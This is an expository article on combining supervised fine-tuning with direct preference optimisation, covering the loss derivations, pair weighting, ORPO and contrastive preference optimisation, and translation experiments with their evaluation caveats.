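# Direct preference optimisation after supervised fine-tuning

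## Two training stages and their loss functions

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which one answer is labelled as better. Developers usually apply it after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to imitate example answers. Both stages follow pre-training, which teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, and SFT and DPO then train it to answer questions the way its developers want.

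In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to people's judgements of answers, then train the language model by trial and error to score well on it. DPO needs neither the reward model nor the trial and error. Like SFT, it trains the language model by minimising a loss function on a fixed dataset. Most disagreements about how to combine the two stages concern which answers each loss makes more likely, which it makes less likely and which it doesn't constrain.

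### One prompt and two kinds of data

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives an example of two replies to a customer who asks for an update on an order that is several days late. One apologises for the delay and promises that staff are doing their best to sort it out. The other says the package "will get there when it gets there".

The customer's message is the prompt, $x$. A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers. It assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every string of text $y$, including both replies, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

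A demonstration is a single answer that the policy should imitate. For the late parcel, a trained agent might look up the order and write a reply that apologises and gives a new delivery date. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, with a label that marks which one was chosen. Here the apologetic reply is the chosen answer, $y_w$ (w for "winning"), and the curt one is the rejected answer, $y_l$.

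A demonstration is presented as an answer worth copying, while a preference label only ranks one answer above another. The apologetic reply wins the comparison even though it gives the customer neither the status nor the date they asked for. But preference labels are easier to collect. Rafailov and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one, and Xiao and Zhu use the parcel example to show how a language model can do the comparing.

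### The SFT loss

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is a product of token probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before it, and $T$ is the answer's length. The SFT loss on one demonstration is this sum with its sign reversed:

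$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a demonstration probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The whole answer has probability 0.1, and the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 2.30. More than half of the loss comes from the least likely token, and training pushes hardest to raise that token's probability.

The sum covers only the answer's tokens. As Xiao and Zhu explain, the usual implementation feeds the prompt and the answer to the model as one sequence and sets the loss on the prompt's tokens to zero, so that the model learns to write answers but not prompts. The same method allows training on a long conversation in a single pass, with only the assistant's turns counting towards the loss.

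This formula refers only to the demonstration. When the demonstration gains probability, other answers must lose some in total, because probabilities sum to one, but the loss function does not determine which ones. The curt reply about the parcel could become less likely, stay equally likely, or even become more likely if it shares a lot of wording with the demonstration.

### From preferences to a reward

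DPO's loss looks odd at first sight, and the easiest way to understand it is to follow the derivation in Rafailov and colleagues. It begins with a model of how people choose. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952 for comparisons of any kind, and chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale. Each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends on the gap between the two scores:

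$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal rewards, people split evenly between them. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer 73% of the votes, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The derivation depends on the fact that adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these shares.

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model by choosing the scores under which the observed labels are most probable. That means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs. They then train the policy to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of a model that is normally the SFT checkpoint:

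$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second part is a penalty for distance. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If the two parcel replies were the only possible answers and the reference policy gave each of them 50%, a policy that gave them 90% and 10% would have a divergence of 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues include this penalty because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on, and because without it the policy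 can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and SFT and RLHF use it in opposite directions. The average SFT loss over a dataset equals a constant plus the divergence of the policy from the distribution of demonstrations, averaged over the demonstrations. The loss is therefore high when the policy gives very low probability to answers that the demonstrators gave, including bad ones. The RLHF penalty averages over the policy's own answers, so it is large when the policy often gives answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

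### The optimum in closed form

The next step is to find the policy that solves the maximisation exactly. Both parts of the objective are averages over answers from $\pi$, so they fit into a single average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

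This is almost a KL divergence. The one obstacle is that the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and defines a new policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the minimiser.

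The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, and grows faster when β is smaller. Suppose the reference policy finds two answers equally likely, and their rewards differ by 0.5. At β = 1, the better answer becomes 1.65 times as likely as the worse one, a split of about 62% to 38%. At β = 0.1, it becomes 148 times as likely, leaving the worse answer with less than 1%. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

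This formula was known before 2023. It is of little practical use on its own because computing $Z(x)$ requires summing a term for every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ answers of twenty tokens.

### The implicit reward and the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

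The reward still includes the unmanageable sum $Z(x)$, but this sum depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. The remaining term, called the implicit reward, is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of the answer to the reference policy's. It can be computed for any language model by scoring the answer twice, once with each set of parameters.

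Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, implicit rewards can express every set of preferences. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same best policy. Every family of reward functions related in this way includes one with the form of an implicit reward.

The margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one:

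$$m = \beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l), \qquad \rho_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected answer. Each is the change in that answer's log-probability from its value under the reference policy.

Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and asking, as before, for the parameters under which the labels are most probable gives the DPO loss on one pair:

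$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the language model in the reward model's place. The derivation uses the KL penalty, but the loss has no separate term for it. Training does not require sampling answers from the policy or measuring its divergence from the reference policy. The loss depends on the two policies only through the probabilities they assign to the two answers in each pair in the dataset.

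### The gradient and the weight on each pair

The gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and training steps the opposite way. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference policy is frozen, so its probabilities drop out when the chain rule reaches the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

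The bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Its first half is the update SFT would make if the chosen answer were a demonstration. The bracket is multiplied by a weight, $\sigma(-m)$, between 0 and 1. The weight is close to 1 when the rejected answer has a much higher implicit reward than the chosen one, and it shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weight. (An appendix to the DPO paper prints the weight with its sign reversed; the version in the main text is correct.)

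The reference policy affects the gradient only through the weight on each pair, so it changes the size of each pair's contribution but not its direction.

At the first step of training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every log-ratio is zero. Suppose that β = 0.1, a common choice, and that later in training the chosen answer's log-ratio is +2 and the rejected answer's is −3. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and the rejected answer is about 20 times less likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The table gives the loss and the weight for this pair and some others.

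| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| +20 | −30 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The second and third rows have the same margin, loss and weight, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Yet in the third row the chosen answer has become 148 times less likely than at the start, and the rejected one about 22,000 times less likely. Training can lower the loss by making the chosen answer more likely, or by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. In the second case, the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has judged. Researchers observe chosen answers losing probability in practice.

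The loss also leaves open which of the two answers the finished model prefers. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, rearrange the margin to bring this out. Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the policy's log-probability of the chosen answer minus its log-probability of the rejected one, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the same quantity under the reference policy. Then

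$$m = \beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

In their example β is 1, the reference policy favours the rejected answer by 3 in log-probability, and the policy still favours it by 1. The margin is therefore 2 and the weight is 0.119, so DPO has nearly stopped correcting a pair that the model still ranks wrongly. The choice of β exaggerates the effect, since at β = 0.1 the same pair has a weight of 0.45. But log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens, so the gaps on long answers can be much larger than 3.

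### Three ways in which demonstrations can hold the policy

The demonstrations used in SFT can constrain the model in three ways during preference training. Papers often use "SFT before DPO" or "DPO with SFT" without specifying which of the three applies.

The starting checkpoint is the weakest constraint on how far the policy moves from the SFT model. Preference training begins from the SFT model's parameters, but the starting point itself does not pull the policy back afterwards. The policy stays close only because training takes a limited number of small steps. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, use a peak learning rate (which sets the step size) of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and at most 10⁻⁶ for the preference stage, with one pass over the data in each.

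SFT also constrains DPO through the reference policy in the DPO loss. This is usually the same SFT checkpoint that DPO training starts from, but the two roles are separate. The demonstrations affect the loss indirectly, through a frozen model trained on them. Where no SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fitting a model to the chosen answers in the preference data. The reference policy can also change between rounds of training. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the previous round's model as the reference policy for each new round, so the original model's constraint weakens every time.

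Some published versions of the DPO loss omit the reference policy. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), which compares SFT alone, DPO alone and SFT followed by DPO, prints one such loss. Under that formula, the weight depends on $\Delta_\theta$ alone, and the starting checkpoint is the only remaining anchor. Results from such a loss are weak evidence about the effect of a reference policy.

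The strongest constraint is an SFT term, a likelihood loss applied throughout preference training. It can use the original demonstrations or treat the chosen answers as demonstrations. The second option is convenient because the chosen answers are already in the dataset, but a chosen answer may only be the better of two poor ones, like the reply that apologises for the parcel but doesn't say where it is. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports this problem in training a large model. The team added a weighted SFT loss on chosen answers to DPO and used a reward model to select examples whose chosen answers were good in their own right.

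Pang and colleagues found that, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, SFT on the chosen solutions helped considerably as a term in the DPO loss but not as a separate stage before DPO. They used the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and built preference pairs from its own correct and incorrect solutions. Ordinary DPO from the chat model reached 61.8% accuracy. Running SFT on the chosen solutions first, then using the result as the starting checkpoint and reference policy for DPO, gave 60.3%. With an SFT term in the loss, accuracy was 73.1% from either starting point. The comparison covers one task and one older model, and the pairs were labelled by checking the final answer, so the size of the gap may not carry over to open-ended chat.

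### The combined loss

Putting the preference term and the SFT term together gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

where λ is the weight of the SFT term. With DPO as the preference term and the chosen answer as the demonstration, this is the loss that Yuan and colleagues test as a baseline. The shape is about as old as DPO itself. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, list two contemporaries of DPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF, that compare answers by a different formula and likewise add a λ-weighted likelihood loss on a good answer.

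The gradient shows what the addition does. Write $w$ for the weight $\sigma(-m)$ and use the chosen answer in the SFT term:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -(\beta w + \lambda)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \beta w\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

Plain DPO pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with the same coefficient, $\beta w$. The SFT term strengthens the upward push on the chosen answer. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on β because, for any given pair, it changes only the size of the DPO gradient, whereas adding the SFT term changes the direction.

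For the pair in the table with a margin of 0.5, the coefficient $\beta w$ is 0.0378. With λ = 0.03, the coefficient on the chosen answer rises to 0.0678, nearly twice that on the rejected one. The second and third rows of the table are also no longer equivalent, because the SFT term is 0.03 × 7 = 0.21 larger for the policy that has lowered the chosen answer's probability. As a pair's margin grows during training, $w$ falls towards zero and the preference term has less effect, while the SFT term keeps pushing the chosen answer's probability up as long as it is below one. Training on the combined loss therefore drifts towards plain imitation on pairs the policy has already learned to rank.

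Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare because papers scale the SFT term differently. Pang and colleagues give it a weight of 1 but divide it by the length of the answer. For a 200-token answer, this is equivalent to λ = 0.005 without the division, much less than λ = 0.03. Liu and colleagues set the weight to ηβ, where η is a separate coefficient, so increasing β also increases the weight of the SFT term.

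Yuan and colleagues write the SFT term as a sum over tokens, without dividing by length. They tried values of λ from 0.01 to 0.5 and stopped at 0.5 because the weighted SFT term was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. That initial DPO loss is always 0.693, so their unweighted SFT loss was roughly 1.4. A sum over an answer of ordinary length would be far larger, so they probably averaged over tokens too. An SFT term that looks large in the training log can still have little effect on the parameters, because losses of similar size can have very different gradients. At the start of training with β = 0.1, the DPO gradient has a coefficient of 0.05 on each answer's log-probability, while an averaged SFT term with λ = 0.5 adds only 0.0025 for a 200-token answer.

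The combined loss can be read in two ways. One reading starts from imitation and treats the preference term as a way to add the information about bad answers that demonstrations lack. The other starts from preference training and treats the SFT term as a way to stop the policy from lowering its loss in the wrong way. Yuan and colleagues take the second reading, and therefore argue that λ should never be so high that imitation dominates. The choice makes no mathematical difference, because dividing the whole loss by λ moves the coefficient from one term to the other without changing the best policy. It matters in practice because it determines which term a developer treats as the default and which one needs justification.

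Four views on that question run through the literature:

- Imitation needs a preference term, because a model that only copies its examples copies their faults as well and never learns which answers to avoid.
- DPO's reference policy is anchor enough, so a good SFT checkpoint and a sensible β make an SFT term unnecessary.
- The examples must stay in the loss, because the reference policy controls only how hard each pair pulls and cannot keep good answers probable by itself.
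- Preference training is largely imitation in another form, and the contrast between the two stages is shallower than their formulas suggest.

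## The case that imitation needs a preference term

SFT can work exactly as intended and still give a model the faults of its examples. Suppose that 70% of the demonstrations for late-parcel enquiries give the new delivery date and 30% leave it out. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat these as the only two answers, one complete and one incomplete. If the policy gives the complete answer with probability $p$, the average SFT loss is

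$$-0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest where $0.7/p = 0.3/(1-p)$, which means $p = 0.7$. A perfectly trained policy therefore omits the date in 30% of its replies. A policy that gave the date 90% of the time would have a higher loss, 0.76 instead of 0.61. More demonstrations from the same agents would not help, because the loss would still be lowest at the agents' own rate of omission.

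Now suppose that people who see one answer of each kind prefer the complete one 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds by $e^{1.39/\beta}$, which equals $4^{1/\beta}$. With the SFT policy as the reference, the odds of a complete answer become

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times 4^{1/\beta}$$

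At β = 1 the odds are 9.3 to 1, so about 90% of replies are complete. At β = 0.5 they are 37 to 1, or 97%. At β = 0.1 they pass two million to one.

The comparisons in this example are no more accurate than the demonstrations, since a fifth of them favour the wrong answer. But SFT trains the model to match a frequency, while the preference objective uses the 80% as evidence about a score, then shifts probability towards the higher-scoring answer. This shift happens even if the majority is wrong. If reviewers prefer padded answers 60% of the time, the optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of padding by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

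Real datasets rarely contain ten demonstrations for one prompt. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) points out that most have a single target for each prompt. The 70/30 split is then spread across many similar prompts, and the model has to infer from them which of two new answers is better, without ever seeing a comparison.

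### Where each loss puts its emphasis

In a 100-token reply, the delivery date might take up four tokens. The SFT loss weights each token's log-probability equally, whether the token belongs to the date or to "kind regards". Unlikely tokens get larger updates, but they are not necessarily the important ones. An odd turn of phrase can produce a larger update than the point where the agent starts to give the date.

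SFT also cannot single out a bad alternative. When it raises one token's score, it lowers the scores of all the other tokens at that position, each in proportion to its current probability. If a harmless synonym and a factual error have the same probability, their scores fall by the same amount.

A preference pair supplies some of the missing emphasis, because DPO ignores whatever the two answers have in common at the start. Write $\delta_t(y)$ for the change in one token's log-probability from its value under the reference policy:

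$$\delta_t(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer's log-ratio is the sum of these changes. If the two answers share their first $k$ tokens, the first $k$ changes are identical, because each token follows the same context in both. They cancel in the margin:

$$m = \beta \left[ \sum_{t>k} \delta_t(y_w) - \sum_{t>k} \delta_t(y_l) \right]$$

Suppose two replies begin "Thank you for getting in touch. Your parcel is late, and". One ends "it will arrive on Tuesday" and the other "we are looking into it". If training has raised the log-probability of the opening by 0.5, raised that of the first ending by 1 and lowered that of the second by 1, the log-ratios of the whole replies are 1.5 and −0.5. They differ by 2, as do those of the endings alone. The opening adds nothing to the margin or the gradient, so the whole signal comes from the endings,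 where one agent gives a date and the other doesn't. SFT on the first reply would use part of its update to make the opening more likely.

Only a shared opening cancels exactly. A closing sentence that appears in both replies follows different text in each, so its probabilities differ and it stays in the margin. The label also doesn't identify which of the later differences mattered. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about training language models, gives the example of two correct explanations of gradient descent, one within the requested two sentences and one a page long. That pair isolates concision fairly well. If the chosen answer is also friendlier, more accurate and better formatted, the model can't learn from the pair which quality led to the choice.

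### Earlier losses that added ranking to likelihood

Summarisation researchers met this problem before DPO existed. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested BART, a standard summarisation model of the time, on its own summaries of news articles. For each article, they took the candidates with the highest and lowest ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with a human-written summary. BART gave the better candidate a higher probability only 54.8% of the time, barely above chance. They attributed this to the target of likelihood training. A model with zero loss gives the human summary all the probability, and the loss does not rank the other summaries against each other.

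BRIO adds a ranking loss to the likelihood loss. The ranking loss penalises the model whenever a worse candidate's length-adjusted log-probability comes within a set margin of a better one's. Ranking accuracy rose to 79.6%, and the ROUGE-1 score on one news dataset rose from 44.3 to 47.8. The best result came from weighting the ranking loss 100 times as heavily as the likelihood loss. The likelihood loss was still necessary, because a model trained on the ranking loss alone could score summaries but could no longer write them.

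Zhao and colleagues used a similar method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). They sampled candidates from a fine-tuned model, ranked them by similarity to the human-written target and trained on the ranking, with a second loss to keep the model close to the fine-tuned one. The best version improved ROUGE scores by about 5% on average across four summarisation datasets.

Both methods teach the model to rank candidates, but they score each candidate by its similarity to the reference text. If the reference omits a fact, a summary that also omits it will rank well. Training the model to do better than the demonstrations requires a judgement of quality that doesn't depend on them.

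### ORPO and the rise of rejected answers

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) used SFT to train a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen answers from a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, and tracked the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers. Both rose together, and some rejected answers ended up more likely than the chosen ones. Pang and colleagues saw a similar rise on maths problems. The rejected answers probably became more likely because they share topic, format and wording with the chosen answers to the same prompts.

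This shows that SFT discriminates poorly, but not that it does harm. Part of the rise comes from the model learning to write dialogue, which any chatbot needs to do.

Their remedy, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds a penalty to SFT and dispenses with both the reference policy and the separate SFT stage. Let $P(y)$ be the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which removes the effect of length. The loss is

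$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

If $P$ is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, their odds are 1 and 0.67. The odds ratio is 1.5, and the penalty is 0.51 before multiplying by λ. At an odds ratio of 4, the penalty falls to 0.22. The same two answers have a probability ratio of only 1.25, so a loss built on that ratio would require a wider gap between them. Hong and colleagues prefer odds because they argue that such a loss would suppress the rejected answer's tokens too strongly in a model that is still learning the task.

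With λ = 1, the chosen answers gained about as much probability as under SFT alone, while the rejected answers lost probability. ORPO also improved the finished models. With GPT-4 as the judge, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) beat an older OpenAI model in 48.4% of comparisons after SFT, 50.6% after SFT and then DPO, and 71.8% after ORPO. The gap probably overstates ORPO's advantage, because some of the baselines worked poorly. Llama 2's output after SFT and DPO, for example, was too broken to evaluate.

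### Flawed references in translation

Machine translation is a good test of the argument about faulty demonstrations because its demonstrations look authoritative. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) examines FLORES-200, a widely used set of human-written translations. In one example, a Chinese sentence gives the full name of Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council, but the English reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" without explaining the abbreviation. GPT-4 and ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, both named the council.

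The team then compared model translations with the references for 2,009 sentences in each direction between English and five other languages: German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. They scored both against the source sentence alone, using two large learned metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET. The table shows how often each model outscored the reference.

| Direction | Model | Wins by KIWI-XXL | Wins by XCOMET |
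|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | ALMA-13B-LoRA | 73.2% | 60.2% |
| Into English | GPT-4 | 79.4% | 54.3% |
| From English | ALMA-13B-LoRA | 42.2% | 35.5% |
| From English | GPT-4 | 49.1% | 38.1% |

For translation from English, the references still had the higher average on both metrics, so the evidence of faulty demonstrations is mostly about translation into English. But FLORES-200 began as English sentences, which translators turned into the other languages, so the English "reference" is the original text, and the Chinese translator may have added the council's name. A model that trains on the pair still learns to drop information from its source, so the example is a bad demonstration, but it isn't evidence of careless translation.

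### Contrastive preference optimisation

To train a model to translate better than its references, Xu and colleagues collected three translations of each sentence: the reference, GPT-4's and ALMA's. They averaged the two metrics' scores, took the highest-scoring translation as the chosen answer and the lowest as the rejected one, and discarded the third. Many rejected translations were good ones with a small omission or a clumsy phrase. The full dataset had about 22,000 pairs, including a small batch labelled by humans that made little difference to the results.

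Their loss, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), combines a preference term with an SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The first part is the DPO loss with a uniform reference policy, which gives every answer the same probability. The reference probabilities then cancel, so training doesn't require storing or running a second model. The second part is an SFT term on the chosen answer with λ = 1. *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares many such losses, notes that this one resembles ORPO in dropping the reference policy and keeping an SFT term.

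Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that the first part, up to a constant, is an upper bound on the DPO loss with an ideal reference policy. The proof assumes that the ideal policy gives the chosen answer probability 1. The rejected answer must then have probability 0, which makes the constant infinite, so the case for CPO has to rest on its experimental results.

They trained ALMA in several ways on the same pairs and tested each version on sentences from the 2021 and 2022 WMT, an annual translation competition. The scores are averages over the five languages.

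| Training | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA-13B-LoRA) | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| SFT on chosen translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

In translation from English, SFT on the chosen translations slightly lowered the KIWI-XXL and XCOMET scores, while CPO raised them by 3.1 and 1.3 points respectively. By the calibration Xu and colleagues use, a difference of 1.24 points on either metric matches human judgement about 80% of the time. CPO's lead over SFT exceeds 1.24 points on both metrics for translation from English, but on neither for translation into English.

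SFT alone achieved about 70% of CPO's gain on XCOMET and half of its gain on KIWI-XXL for translation into English, the direction in which the references had lost most often. Replacing the references with better demonstrations therefore produced much of the gain where the references were worst, and the preference term mattered most where they were comparatively good.

The preference term did not succeed by itself either. DPO scored below SFT in all four columns, and removing either half of the CPO loss lowered translation quality. The experiment is evidence for adding comparisons to imitation, but not for replacing imitation with them.

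### Whether the metrics flattered CPO

The same two metrics selected the training pairs and graded the results, so the model could have learned to score well on them without translating better. Xu and colleagues tested for this by rebuilding the pairs with one metric at a time. Both resulting models improved on both metrics. On each metric, the model trained on that metric's selections scored highest, but it beat the model trained on the other metric's selections by no more than 0.44 points.

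This check cannot expose a bias that both metrics share, and they may share one because they come from the same family of models. BLEURT, a learned metric from outside the family, rose by 1.0 point for translation from English and 0.8 for translation into English. BLEU, which counts word overlap with the reference, fell from 31.9 to 27.0 for translation from English. Xu and colleagues say this is because BLEU cannot credit a good translation that uses different words, which is plausible given what they found in the references.

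"Contrastive Preference Optimization" also argues, less convincingly, that CPO's gains can't come from metric bias because SFT and DPO on the same pairs failed to raise the scores for translation from English. But a loss that is better at raising a metric's scores will also be better at exploiting the metric's errors.

As a more direct check, four bilingual speakers rated the model's Chinese-to-English translations of 400 sentences, from before and after CPO, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rose from 4.86 to 5.16. The CPO model scored higher on 37.5% of the sentences, lower on 22.2% and the same on the rest. This is decent evidence that CPO improved the model. However, the raters saw no translations from the SFT or DPO versions, so their scores don't establish that the preference term was responsible.

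Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, give more reason for caution. The CPO model had roughly matched GPT-4 on the automatic scores, but it came last of five systems when they asked a professional linguist to rate translations of 200 Chinese sentences into English. It scored 66 out of 100, against 79 for GPT-4 and 80 for Google Translate. A second linguist's ratings of English-to-German translations showed no significant differences. The combination of metrics that Xu and colleagues had used to choose translations picked one of the linguists' favourites less than half the time.

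Agrawal and colleagues also trained a different model on the CPO pairs, and its translations became significantly longer. The chosen translations in those pairs, often GPT-4's, were longer on average than the rejected ones. Some of the change from CPO was probably a shift toward GPT-4's style. These findings do not cancel the improvement over the original ALMA, which the group did not rate, but they do weaken the claim of parity with GPT-4.

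### What the rejected answer contributes

In another CPO experiment, Xu and colleagues changed only the rejected translations. They replaced each one with a damaged copy of the chosen translation, made by deleting words with a probability of 15% and swapping neighbouring words with a probability of 30%. In translation from English, KIWI-XXL fell from 85.74 to 83.13 and XCOMET from 94.05 to 92.80, almost back to ALMA's starting scores. The drops were smaller in translation into English, at 0.25 and 0.88 points respectively.

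Both runs used the same loss and the same chosen answers, so the difference in results must come from what the model learned to avoid. A model that already writes fluently learns little from being trained to avoid scrambled sentences. This comparison supports a preference term better than the main comparison with SFT does, although it relies on the same metrics.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) tested how bad a rejected answer should be by sorting sampled answers into seven reward levels and building 21 preference datasets from them. DPO worked best when the rejected answer's reward was about two standard deviations below the mean for its prompt.

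Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the rejected answer matters less than the quality of the chosen one. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT, gave each prompt five answers of graded quality, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat answers. With the best answer always chosen, moving the rejected answer from the second-best grade to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. With the worst answer always rejected, moving the chosen answer from the second-lowest grade to the best raised it from 25.8% to 36.5%.

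These results fit the CPO experiment if the main requirement is that the text be plausible. Pan and colleagues used real answers at every grade, while the noised translations were broken text.

### Cleaner demonstrations as an alternative

The fault in the parcel example could be fixed without preference training, by deleting the incomplete demonstrations. SFT would then teach the model to give the date every time, compared with 97% of the time after preference training at β = 0.5. Anyone who can recognise a fault well enough to label it can also filter it out. Sebastian Raschka accepts that a well-designed SFT dataset may be all an application needs, and would add preference tuning only for a measured failure that preference pairs capture well.

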